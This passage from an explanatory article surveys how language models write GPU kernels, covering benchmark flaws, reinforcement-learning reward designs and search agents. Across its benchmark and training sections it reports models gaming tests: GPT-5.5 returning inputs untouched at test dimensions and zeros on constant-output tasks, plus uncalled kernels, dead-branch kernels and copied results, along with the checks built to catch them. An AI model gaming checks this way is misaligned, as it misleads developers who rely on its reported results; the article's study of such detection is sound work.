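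Version 0.1 also enlarged the Level 1 and 2 tasks, so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. METR had earlier removed 43 tasks from its own version of the benchmark. Some had outputs that were all around 0.01 or smaller, as in the example with zeros. Others had a constant output, such as the average of a softmax, which is always one divided by the number of entries. The lab repaired the tasks it could and replaced the rest. It also added a function that draws inputs from several distributions, but left it off by default.

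### KernelBench-Verified

Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford tested seven models in May 2026 on an H200, a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory. They made the test harder in two ways.

The first was to require correct outputs on four versions of each input: the original, and the original multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The models didn't know about the other three. The standard ReLU task uses only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input untouched if it had exactly the test's dimensions, for a speedup of 374x. The kernel computed ReLU properly for any other size, so varying the input size would not have caught the shortcut, but negative inputs did. Comparing the kernel's speed with the hardware limit would also have caught it. Reading and writing the test's 1.6 billion numbers takes at least 2.7 milliseconds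 on an H200, so a real 374x speedup would be possible only if PyTorch took at least a second.

Testing on the hidden inputs also revealed unintentional mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is algebraically correct but loses precision when the two figures are large and nearly equal. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

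The second change was a faster baseline, PyTorch with TF32 turned on. TF32 is a mode, available on NVIDIA's chips since the A100, that multiplies 32-bit matrices up to eight times faster by keeping fewer digits. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line, but KernelBench had timed PyTorch without it. With both changes, GPT-5.5's mean speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, which is slower than PyTorch. (The mean is geometric, so a 2x speedup and a 2x slowdown cancel out.) On Level 2, most of the drop came from the new baseline, which cut GPT-5.5's mean from 1.67x to 0.88x, while the hidden inputs lowered it by only another 0.03x. The hidden inputs had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered the mean from 1.37x to 1.17x against the old baseline.

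| Model | Mean speedup, all tasks, 32-bit | Tasks faster than PyTorch, 32-bit | Mean speedup, Level 2, 32-bit | Mean speedup, Level 2, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88x | 53% | 0.85x | 1.63x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80x | 51% | 0.73x | 1.24x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61x | 40% | 0.57x | 1.08x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60x | 42% | 0.62x | 0.98x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57x | 41% | 0.60x | 0.81x |
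| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48x | 43% | 0.65x | 1.19x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47x | 41% | 0.62x | 1.10x |

The last column shows results with 16-bit numbers, the usual choice for large models. PyTorch uses the chip's fast matrix circuits by default at this precision, but five of the seven models still beat it on Level 2. Zhang and colleagues explain that faster multiplication leaves memory traffic as a larger share of the running time, so fusion saves more.

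The 32-bit comparison may also be too harsh. Zhang and colleagues retimed the PyTorch code but didn't regenerate or alter the kernels. A kernel that uses NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication without turning on TF32 therefore seems to run at full precision while the baseline runs at lower precision. They acknowledge that the new baseline penalizes kernels that rely on the library. One kernel that fused the steps after a matrix multiplication scored 1.70x with 16-bit numbers and 0.21x with 32-bit ones. By their figures, those later steps take only 0.15 of the 0.95 milliseconds in the 32-bit baseline, which hardly explains why the kernel is almost five times slower. Running the multiplication without TF32 could explain it. If so, part of the drop to 0.88x comes from omitting the one line of code that turns on TF32.

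The error tolerance also affects the measured speedup. Tightening KernelBench-Verified's tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises GPT-5.5's mean speedup on single operations from 0.90x to 1.25x. The mean covers only correct kernels, and the stricter test rejects many kernels that add up long lists of numbers, which tend to be slow.

Each model wrote five kernels per task without seeing any error messages or timings, and only its fastest correct one counted. Engineers and agents normally use such feedback, and R1's improvement over ten rounds suggests that it would have raised the scores. The trade publication Diario TI makes the same point about CUDA Agent, a system trained by reinforcement learning. CUDA Agent's developers report that it beats PyTorch's compiler on 92 to 100 percent of the tasks at each level, and a single-turn test doesn't refute that claim. However, Zhang and colleagues compared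 the kernels with ordinary PyTorch and expect that using its compiler as the baseline would have widened the gap on Levels 2 and 3.

### What the tests leave out

KernelBench and KernelBench-Verified test only the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass to compute how the model's weights should change, and Sakana's stricter benchmark tests both. But a kernel that matches the reference output on random inputs may still make a training run unstable, because small errors can build up over weeks.

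Benchmarks can also miss errors that appear only at sizes they don't test. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, criticizes benchmarks for fixing the shape, number format and tolerance for each kernel. Zhang and colleagues fixed the sizes deliberately because writing a kernel for one known size is a normal way to make it fast. They accepted as legitimate a GPT-5.5 kernel for a vision network that adds up only the first 128 terms of each sum. The test uses exactly 128 terms, but the network's default is 512, and at that size the kernel would silently give wrong answers. An engineer reusing the code would need to know about this limit, and no benchmark score measures how easy a kernel is to understand and maintain.

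A fast kernel also can't be used if it takes so much memory that the model no longer fits on the chip. KernelBench-Verified measures memory use, and 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory. Like METR's tests, all of these tests run on one GPU and leave out communication between chips.

### How quickly people find the flaws

These flaws matter less if people can find and fix them quickly, and quick tests help with that. At 15 milliseconds a run, timing the PyTorch side of all 200 Level 1 and 2 tasks takes about five minutes, excluding loading and setup. Sakana issued its correction within four days. People can also inspect published kernels long after their release. A year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) returned to Sakana's archive for 59 tasks. For each task, it rejected the fastest kernels one by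 one until it found one that neither cheated nor merely called PyTorch. MiniMax, by contrast, had to train larger models to discover what was wrong with its hybrid attention.

But somebody has to think of the right test before anyone can rerun it. TF32 takes one line to turn on, yet according to Zhang and colleagues, none of the earlier repairs to KernelBench dealt with it. The slow baseline lasted from the February 2025 paper until July 2026. Three tasks whose correct output is always zero also stayed in the benchmark until then, and GPT-5.5 had recognized all three and returned zeros, for speedups of up to 235x. A model trained on a flawed test may learn to exploit the flaw before anyone notices, so developers build defenses into the training itself.

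The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab finds that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect, so it advises people to inspect any kernel with a high score. A verifier is supposed to replace this slow human review. An expert spending ten minutes on each kernel would need about nine working days to review the 453 that passed KernelBench-Verified and beat its baseline. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code first, which left 48 kernels that at least one model had flagged, or about a day's work for the expert.

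Both models flagged six kernels, and a manual review classed four of those as hacks. One, by Kimi K2.6, multiplied the rows of a large table by the wrong numbers, but the task required only the average of a billion random entries, and the error hardly changed that average. Eight more kernels, flagged by only one of the models, used incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance, so more than four kernels were wrong.

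The review also seems to be wrong about a kernel that was nearly correct. The kernel computes running products and stops once a product reaches exactly zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. Those zeros are correct unless a later input is infinite or not a valid number. Zhang and colleagues write that inputs above 1 would break the kernel, but if such inputs keep the product from reaching zero, the kernel doesn't stop early. The test data mainly affects the kernel's 4.3x speedup, because products of random numbers below 1 shrink to zero after about 150 steps.

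## Training models to write kernels by reinforcement learning

The tests that grade a finished kernel can also train a model to write better ones, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One round of training

Each round of training starts with a task, usually some PyTorch code and a request for a faster kernel. The model writes several attempts, often 16. A test program compiles each one, checks its output and times the ones that pass. It converts the results into numerical rewards, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters.

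Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, give a complete reward function. If p is the share of tests passed and S is the speedup, an attempt earns

−a, if it doesn't compile

−b × (1 − p), if it compiles but fails some tests

c × clip(log₂ S, −0.5, 4), if it passes every test

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of speed adds the same amount to the reward. Clipping limits the logarithm to the range −0.5 to 4, so speedups beyond 16x add nothing more and one implausible timing can't dominate the training. The full version also subtracts a small penalty for uneven running times and adds a score for code structure.

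Most kernel-training systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In an example with four attempts and a, b and c all set to 1, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 1.19.

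| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | −1 | −1.375 | −1.15 |
| Passes half the tests | −0.5 | −0.875 | −0.73 |
| Correct, 2x speedup | +1 | +0.625 | +0.52 |
| Correct, 4x speedup | +2 | +1.625 | +1.36 |

The algorithm then makes every token of the two correct kernels more likely and every token of the two failures less likely, in proportion to the advantages. It can't identify from one group which line made a kernel fast, so it has to average over many groups.

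When the weights penalize failure more heavily, the model learns more about writing valid code and less about speed. Mahmud and colleagues set a to 3, b to 2 and c to 1. The four advantages then become −1.43, −0.39, +0.65 and +1.17, and the gap between the 2x and the 4x kernel shrinks from 0.84 to 0.52.

If all four attempts fail to compile, each earns −1, the mean is −1, and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from these failures.

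### Getting the first successes

Groups like this are common when a model is weak. If it writes a correct kernel in 1 percent of its attempts, 85 percent of its groups of 16 contain no correct kernel. At a success rate of 10 percent, the share of such groups drops to 19 percent.

The starting model matters a great deal. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues first tried a model with 7 billion parameters in *Kevin* (2025), but it cheated and failed to learn, so they moved to the stronger QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), Tehrani, Emara and colleagues chose GPT-5 after rewards leveled off quickly with open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

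A weaker model can first imitate examples. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write solutions to 8,000 tasks, revising each over five rounds, and trained a small model on them before starting reinforcement learning. Developers can also adjust the difficulty of the tasks. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model chain up to five PyTorch operations into new tasks, then removed those that were too easy or too hard, leaving 6,000.

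Even so, Dai and colleagues' first run collapsed after 17 training steps. They blame the rarity of CUDA, which makes up less than 0.01 percent of the text that language models learn from, so a model can give some CUDA tokens very low probabilities. One program generates the attempts and another computes the updates, and the two round numbers differently. When a token's probability is near one in a billion, rounding alone can make the two programs' estimates of it differ by a large factor, and the size of the update depends on the ratio between those estimates. After they added a warm-up, in which the model practiced on single attempts and then imitated its own successful sessions with tools, training stayed stable for at least 150 steps.

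Partial credit is another way to give failed kernels different rewards, but researchers disagree about how well it works. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels that merely compiled, their model began to write kernels that compiled and did nothing else right. In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 0.17 points to a kernel that compiles but fails every test, and at least 0.90 to a correct one. Partial credit may be safe when it is this small next to the reward for a correct kernel.

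### Credit for a failed first draft

Engineers seldom get a kernel right the first time, and a broken draft may contain the idea that later makes the kernel fast. Baronio and colleagues trained their model, Kevin, on sequences of four drafts, with feedback from the tests after each one. A wrong draft scores 0 and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup. The reward for draft t is its own score plus a shrinking share of the later scores:

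R(t) = s(t) + 0.4 × s(t+1) + 0.4² × s(t+2) + …

Suppose that the first draft fails, the second is correct but takes twice as long as PyTorch (0.5x), and the third reaches 2x. The scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3, and the rewards are 0.69, 1.72 and 2.3. If each draft received only its own score, the failed one would earn nothing even if the other two depended on it. If every draft received the best score, all three would earn 2.3, whatever they contributed. The formula is a compromise, but it credits a draft for later scores based only on the order of the drafts, so a useless first draft that the model threw away before starting again would also earn 0.69.

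Kevin was trained on 180 of the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and tested on the other 20 plus 80 new tasks of the same kind. With 16 sequences of eight drafts per task, Kevin produced a correct kernel for 82 percent of the test tasks, compared with 56 percent for QwQ-32B before training. The best kernel's mean speedup over ordinary PyTorch, counting failures as zero, rose from 0.53x to 1.10x.

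That figure is for the best of 128 drafts. The best kernel in an average sequence of eight drafts reached only 0.40x. A version of the model trained on single attempts also solved 82 percent of the tasks, but its mean speedup was 0.85x. Assigning credit across drafts thus made the kernels faster but did not increase the number of tasks solved.

### A bias in the group average

GRPO compares each attempt with an average that includes the attempt itself. Liu and colleagues show that this makes the updates too small. The average of N rewards consists of the attempt's own reward divided by N, plus a part that comes from the other attempts. That second part doesn't depend on what this attempt contains, so subtracting it makes no difference to the expected update. Subtracting the attempt's own share removes 1/N of the signal:

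expected update = (1 − 1/N) × correct update

The derivation covers the version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With 16 attempts the update is 6 percent too small, and with two it is half the correct size. A higher learning rate would cancel this error if the number of attempts stayed constant, but some sequences of drafts end early or run out of room in the model's memory. Fewer attempts therefore remain at the later drafts, and the model learns less from those drafts than it should.

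The corrected method compares each attempt with the average of the others. In the group of four above, the 4x kernel earned 2 and the other three averaged −0.17, so the difference is 2.17 instead of 1.625. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the corrected method produced more kernels that beat PyTorch than ordinary GRPO did at every draft. Ordinary GRPO stopped improving after about 200 steps.

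### Lazy kernels

Liu and colleagues also found that their model learned to do the minimum. The share of kernels that were at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share with a speedup of 1.2x or more stalled after about 100 training steps. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. That kernel took 0.014 percent of the GPU's running time, so speeding it up could not have made a noticeable difference. In a better solution to another task, the model's own kernels accounted for 86 percent of the running time.

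They therefore added this share, measured with a profiler, to the reward. A correct kernel earns

1 + speedup (at most 3) + share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels

They also discarded training examples with a share below 0.3 and kept only some of those between 0.3 and 0.4. Together, the two changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2x.

The new term can encourage slow code, although Liu and colleagues argue that it can't, because it never exceeds 1 and the speedup therefore dominates. A model that rewrites the whole program and makes it take twice as long earns 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, while a lazy kernel that leaves the speed unchanged earns about 2. The results suggest that this happened too rarely to spoil the training, but a developer who copies the formula would need to watch for it.

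### Kernels that never run

During training, models also learn the KernelBench trick of writing a kernel that the program never calls. Liu and colleagues record which kernels start on the GPU and mark an attempt wrong if none do. Without this check, training stalled after about 50 steps. The share of cheating attempts on KernelBench Level 2 fell from about 20 percent to 3 percent with the check in place.

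Tehrani and colleagues found six kinds of cheating. Besides uncalled kernels and direct calls to PyTorch's own operations, they list:

- copying PyTorch's finished result with a kernel that changes nothing
- adding zeros or multiplying by ones
- running a kernel and ignoring its output
- placing the kernel in a branch that never runs

They scan the code automatically to check whether any kernel is reachable from the main function, then use GPT-5 to look for the other tricks. A kernel in a dead branch passes the reachability check because the code still refers to it. Liu and colleagues' launch record would catch it, but a kernel that copies a finished result does start on the GPU, so it passes both checks. Catching such cases therefore depends on a language model's judgment, which RLVR was meant to avoid.

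Zhou and colleagues use stricter rules, rejecting any program in which PyTorch still performs part of the main computation. This stops most of these tricks but also forbids some sensible engineering. For example, in Liu and colleagues' solution with 86 percent coverage, the model left a convolution to NVIDIA's library, which was hard to beat.

Dai and colleagues prevent the agent from editing the test files, calling PyTorch's ready-made functions, or accessing the web. They still check correctness on five random inputs, as KernelBench does, so a kernel that works only for that kind of input could earn the full reward.

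### How much the training helped

The table gives the share of tasks for which each system wrote a correct kernel that beat its baseline, before and after reinforcement learning.

| System | Starting model | Kernels per task | Baseline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | QwQ-32B | Best of 16 sequences of 8 | Ordinary PyTorch | 23% | 43% |
| Dr. Kernel (8 billion parameters) | Qwen3-8B after imitating GPT-5 | Third draft | Ordinary PyTorch, Level 2 only | 8.8% | 46.0% |
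| Fine-tuned GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1 | PyTorch's compiler | 14.8% | 21.8% |
| CUDA Agent | Seed1.6 | Agent session of up to 200 turns | PyTorch's compiler | 27.2% | 96.8% |

All four improved, but the rows aren't comparable, partly because of the baseline. Dr. Kernel trained and tested its models on H100s. Its larger model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a speedup of at least 1.2x over ordinary PyTorch with 25.6 percent of its Level 2 kernels, close to GPT-5's 28.6 percent. The figures were only 1.9 and 3.6 percent against PyTorch's compiler, so turning on the compiler would have provided most of what either model gained.

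Tehrani and colleagues work at Makora, a company that builds its own kernel-writing agent. They also used H100s, and their baseline was the compiler from the start. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7 to 77.0 percent on an extended KernelBench of 264 tasks, but it raised the mean speedup only from 0.73x to 0.81x, still slower than the compiler. The reward helps explain the small gain in speed. A correct kernel gets a reward of 1/(1 + e^(0.8 − S)), where S is the speedup, and a wrong one gets zero. Turning a wrong kernel into a correct one at 0.5x therefore adds 0.43 to the reward, while going from 1x to 2x adds only 0.22. Makora's agent, which uses the trained model to search through many versions, reached 2.12x and beat the compiler on 72.9 percent of tasks.

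The same team found that the choice of training tasks can matter more than their number. After training on 100 tasks from KernelBench, GPT-5 solved 56.6 percent of the remaining ones. It solved 41.0 percent after training on 100 random tasks from other sources, and 58.4 percent after training on 1,000. Part of the improvement on a benchmark may therefore come from practice on that style of task.

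*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports mean speedups on an A100, across all 250 KernelBench tasks, of 3.12x over the default baseline and 2.77x over PyTorch's compiler. The median speedup over the default baseline was only 1.42x, because a few very large speedups, of up to 120x, raised the mean. Dai and colleagues object that the system was trained on the tasks it was tested on. This doesn't matter to someone who needs those 250 kernels, but it makes the result a weak guide to how well the model would do on new ones.

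CUDA Agent, developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has the strongest results of the four. Dai and colleagues removed training tasks that closely resembled KernelBench's. They gave a reward of −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for a correct one that ran in over 5 percent less time than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 for one that beat the compiler by the same margin. These fixed steps ignore small differences that could be noise and keep easy tasks with huge speedups from dominating. The trained agent's mean speedup over the compiler was 2.11x, up from 0.69x for the starting model. The results table shows it beating the compiler on 97, 100 and 90 percent of tasks in KernelBench's three levels, though the abstract gives 100, 100 and 92. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the compiler on 66.4 percent of tasks overall. If the baseline left out the faster TF32 mode, as KernelBench's did by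 default, the agent's true lead over the compiler is smaller.

Mahmud and colleagues claim to outperform CUDA Agent, with a mean speedup of 6.41x on KernelBench after training on two A100s. The comparison is doubtful because they measure speedup against a sequential CPU program, a much slower baseline than PyTorch on a GPU. Their figures for Kevin are also identical to those Baronio and colleagues published for a different set of tasks. Their figures for the untrained Qwen-3-32B match those Baronio and colleagues gave for QwQ-32B, a different model.

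### Work from autumn 2026

The newest systems apply this method to other chips and to smaller models. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses it for AMD's GPUs, but trains the model by imitation first because early attempts often fail to compile. *KernelZero* (2026) trains two 7-billion-parameter models, switching between them every 20 steps. One proposes tasks and the other writes the kernels, so the tasks can change as the kernel writer improves.

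In *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model writes scripts that specify which transformations a compiler should apply and how to combine them, rather than writing kernels directly. About 91 percent of its new scripts gave correct results. Reinforcement learning led to faster kernels than imitation alone on 88 of 102 tasks, which suggests that a model learns something from measured running times that it doesn't learn from examples.

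Zhou and colleagues, at Huawei, trained a model with 35 billion parameters to write kernels for the company's Ascend chips. Long sessions overflow the model's memory, so the model periodically replaces its history with a summary, which divides the session into segments. Each segment's reward is the average of the final kernel's score and the change in score during that segment. If the first of two segments raises the score from 0 to 0.90 and the second raises it to 1.10, their rewards are 1.00 and 0.65. A segment that breaks a working kernel loses points even if a later segment repairs it.

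Training improved correctness on a benchmark of 95 Ascend tasks, but the team's testing tools and hardware notes seem to account for the fast kernels. The trained model wrote 68 correct kernels, of which 28 beat ordinary PyTorch. The same model without this training wrote 51 correct kernels when it had the tools and notes, and 28 of those also beat PyTorch. On KernelBench's single operations, the untrained model beat PyTorch on 32 tasks, compared with 23 for the trained model.

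*CudaForge* (2025) had already reported beating Kevin on KernelBench with an agent whose underlying model received no extra training. Dai and colleagues reply that such agents can only be as good as their underlying model, and that developers can give a trained model the same tools. CUDA Agent did much better than the general-purpose models, which supports their argument. But the Ascend results show that researchers can't attribute such a gain to training unless they also test a model without the extra training but with equally good tools.

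### What the training costs

Expert-written kernels are scarce because companies keep most of their best ones private. Tehrani and colleagues compare 96 million samples of Python in one public dataset with 18,162 samples in a public collection that pairs PyTorch code with Triton kernels. A compiler generated those kernels, so a model that imitates them learns the compiler's methods but has no examples of how to outperform it. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit because it needs only the PyTorch code and a test.

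Computing each reward, however, requires running the kernel on a real GPU. Each step of Kevin's training used 8 tasks, with 16 sequences per task and 4 drafts per sequence, or 512 kernels. Over 40 steps, that makes 20,480 kernels. If each takes 30 seconds to compile, check and time, the tests need about 171 GPU-hours, or roughly $500 at $3 an hour. Writing the kernels and updating the model cost extra. Larger runs need more testing time. Tehrani and colleagues stored earlier results to avoid repeating tests, which over three weeks covered about 16 percent of requests and saved 228 hours. If the skipped tests were of typical length, the remaining tests took about 1,200 hours.

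Generated kernels often crash, so Liu and colleagues run each one in a separate process to keep a crash from stopping the training. They allow only one task on a GPU at a time, because a second would distort the timing measurements.

Noise is a particular problem for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If four equally fast kernels are measured at 1.00x, 1.00x, 1.01x and 1.01x, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. These are as large as if the speedups had been 1x and 4x, so the model learns from measurement error. Longer tasks reduce the relative error, so Tehrani and colleagues kept only those that take PyTorch between 1 millisecond and 1 second, and Dai and colleagues set the upper limit at 100 milliseconds.

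### What a research idea lacks

Much of the same training can teach a model to write code for experiments, because a program can check that the code runs and does what the researcher specified. But the idea behind an experiment can't be checked against a reference, the way a kernel's output can be checked against the PyTorch reference for any input.

Comparing attempts within a group also becomes far more expensive when the attempts are ideas for large-scale training. Testing sixteen kernels takes minutes, but if sixteen training ideas each needed a thousand H100s for a month, one group would cost $35 to $52 million at the rents given earlier, and the model would get a single update from it. Smaller experiments cost less, but their results may not hold at full scale.

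Dai and colleagues could generate thousands of tasks because any chain of PyTorch operations that runs has a correct output and a running time to beat. A language model can generate research questions just as easily, but it can't supply a verified answer to each. Past research questions have known answers, but those may already have appeared in the model's training data.

Partial credit has no clear counterpart in research either. A kernel that passes half its tests is usually closer to working than one that doesn't compile, but an experiment that refutes its hypothesis may be worth more than one that weakly supports it. A launch record can show whether a kernel ran, but not whether an idea was responsible for a result. Kevin's formula can reward a failed draft because the successful one follows within four attempts, whereas a failed research idea may prove useful years later in someone else's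 project, too late for the training run to reward it.

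## Agents that search for faster code

A developer who needs one fast kernel can search for it instead of training a model to write it. The search repeatedly changes the code, scores each version with the same verifier used in training, and keeps the versions that score better.

The simplest search generates many independent attempts and keeps the best one, but the gains from extra attempts shrink quickly. By the bell-curve formula given earlier, going from 1,000 attempts to 25,600 raises the expected best from 3.24 to only about 4.1 standard deviations above the average, even with a perfect test. Most systems therefore build new attempts on earlier ones.

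### Choosing what to build on

KernelAgent, which METR built in early 2025, uses parallel tree search. It keeps eight attempts running at once. When one finishes, the program uses the measured speedups to pick either a finished kernel or the original code, then prompts the model to improve it. Several attempts can branch from the same kernel, so the search forms a tree.

Evolutionary search maintains a population of different programs, including some that aren't the fastest. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. It picks a parent program and a few others from a database, shows them to a language model with their scores, and asks it to edit the parent. The system then scores the edited program and adds it to the database. To preserve variety, the database design is based partly on methods that keep the best program of each type and let groups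 of programs evolve separately. A slow program with an unusual structure can therefore survive long enough for a later edit to make it fast.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also update the model's weights during the search, using only the problem they want to solve. Their system, TTT-Discover, runs for 50 rounds. In each round, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 attempts in eight groups, each group starting from one stored solution, and the system then adjusts the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the single best kernel matters. TTT-Discover therefore weights an attempt with reward R by

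w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group)

and uses w − 1 as its advantage, apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The table compares this with subtracting the group's mean, for four invented rewards and β = 5.

| Reward | Reward minus mean | w − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | −1.00 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.98 |
| 1.8 | +0.6 | +0.07 |
| 2.0 | +0.8 | +1.91 |

Subtracting the mean reinforces the two best attempts almost equally, whereas the exponential reinforces almost only the best. The system adjusts β during training because too large a value makes training unstable early on, and too small a value no longer distinguishes between good kernels later.

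To choose a starting point, TTT-Discover gives each stored solution the score

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the highest reward from any attempt that started from that solution, P rises with the solution's rank, and c is a constant. T is the total number of expansions so far, and n is the number from this solution and its descendants. The last term shrinks as n grows, so the search returns to promising solutions that it has explored little.

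*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) splits the work between two models. A model with 8 billion parameters proposes what to try and learns from the results, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the code.

In all these systems, a fixed program decides what the model sees and when to test its code. *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) gives those decisions to the agent. NVIDIA's "agentic variation operator" is a general-purpose coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. It reads documentation, profiles its kernels, reviews old versions and tests whenever it chooses. It saves a new version only if the code is correct and at least as fast as the best so far. A supervising routine suggests new directions when the agent gets stuck. In 24-hour searches without this routine, the best kernel for one attention task took 34.57 microseconds instead of 18.39.

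### METR's KernelAgent study

METR tested KernelAgent on a modified KernelBench. METR reports removing 45 of the 250 tasks, rather than the 43 given earlier, and adding 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Most models had 300 attempts per task, but OpenAI's o1 had 40 because it cost eight times as much. Each task's score was the speedup of the best kernel, or 1x if no kernel beat the PyTorch code, and METR took the geometric mean across tasks.

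In the original KernelBench study, the best kernels that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 wrote had an average speedup of 1.05x. With KernelAgent, the same three models reached 1.81x. The newer o3-mini matched that figure by itself. The best kernels from any model averaged 2.01x.

METR attributes the rise from 1.05x to 1.81x mainly to its scaffold, the program around the model, and to better prompts. The larger budget also contributed. The original study spent less than $1 per problem, while METR spent up to $35 per agent, and speedups were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. These averages can't be compared with the 0.88x that GPT-5.5 scored on KernelBench-Verified, which counts slowdowns in full. METR counts a kernel slower than the original code as 1x, which makes sense for a user, who can always keep the old code. Speedups of 0.5x and 2x on two tasks therefore have a geometric mean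 of 1x on KernelBench-Verified but 1.41x under METR's rule.

METR calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini paid for itself if the original would run for more than 27 hours on an H100. A 1.81x speedup cuts those 27 hours to about 15, so the search costs roughly as much as renting the chip for 12 hours. Human engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, so small projects could rarely justify hiring one. Most of the search cost went to the language model. Running the kernels accounted for 27 percent of the cost with GPT-4o and only 2.5 percent with o1.

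METR warned that these results did not mean that models could automate kernel engineering. The starting code was naive PyTorch, and nobody gave human engineers the same tasks for comparison. METR estimated that a leading developer spends about 100,000 times as much on optimizing inference for one architecture. The agents' kernels were never as sophisticated as the best open-source ones, and the agents failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints.

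### Searches measured against expert code

Later searches targeted code that specialists had already optimized. The starting code isn't always the code that the result is compared with, so the table lists the two separately.

| Search | Starting code | Gain over expert code | Search cost | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues: matrix multiplication for Gemini | Simple or existing tiling rule | 23% average speedup over experts' rule | Days | Google, on input sizes not used in the search |
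| Novikov and colleagues: FlashAttention on GPUs | Code already optimized by a compiler | 32% speedup | Not stated | Google's experts |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues: TriMul | Unoptimized kernel | 1.14x to 2.06x over the best human entry | About $500 | Contest organizers |
| Chen and colleagues: attention on a B200 | Not described | Up to 3.5% over cuDNN and 10.5% over FlashAttention-4 | 7 days | NVIDIA |

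AlphaEvolve's 23 percent speedup came from a rule for dividing large matrices into tiles. Any valid division gives the right product, so the search could change the speed without introducing errors. Google put the rule into production, where it cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The FlashAttention edits could have introduced errors, so the system tested them on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Measurements after deployment showed that the new rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. All these checks were internal, but Google had good reason to do them because its own products depend on the code.

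TTT-Discover had the most independent check of its results. Yuksekgonul and colleagues entered its kernel in a past contest run by GPUMODE, a community of kernel developers. The task was TriMul, a core operation in the protein-folding model AlphaFold. On an H100, the kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 2,368 for the second best. On an A100, it took less than half as long as the best human entry, although the search had timed kernels only on H100s. The researchers claim an improvement of more than 15 percent on every chip, but their B200 figures, 914 microseconds against 1,039, show a 12 percent shorter running time, or a speedup of 1.14x.

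The organizers found that the kernel used much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better. It fused more of the small steps and left the large matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library. They also warned that its 16-bit storage, which the contest allowed, could cause numerical instability in full workloads.

The best kernel from 25,600 independent attempts by the same model ran in 5,390 microseconds on the H100, slower than the fifth-best human entry. TTT-Discover's kernel was much faster, which shows that the rest of the method helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the weights because TTT-Discover also built on earlier attempts. On a second contest task, a form of attention used by DeepSeek, its kernels were no better than the top human entry. The contest used an AMD chip, but the search had to time its kernels on NVIDIA's H200.

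The $500 covers running and training the model but not the GPUs used to time the kernels. If each test took ten seconds, 25,600 tests would add 71 GPU-hours, or $213 at $3 an hour.

NVIDIA's agent was compared with stronger competitors, FlashAttention-4 and the attention kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed-source library. Each had taken months of manual work on Blackwell chips. Over seven days, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. In one step, a profile showed that one group of threads had run out of registers, the fastest storage on the chip, while another had registers to spare. The agent reassigned some of the spare registers to the first group, which sped up one type of attention by 2.1 percent.

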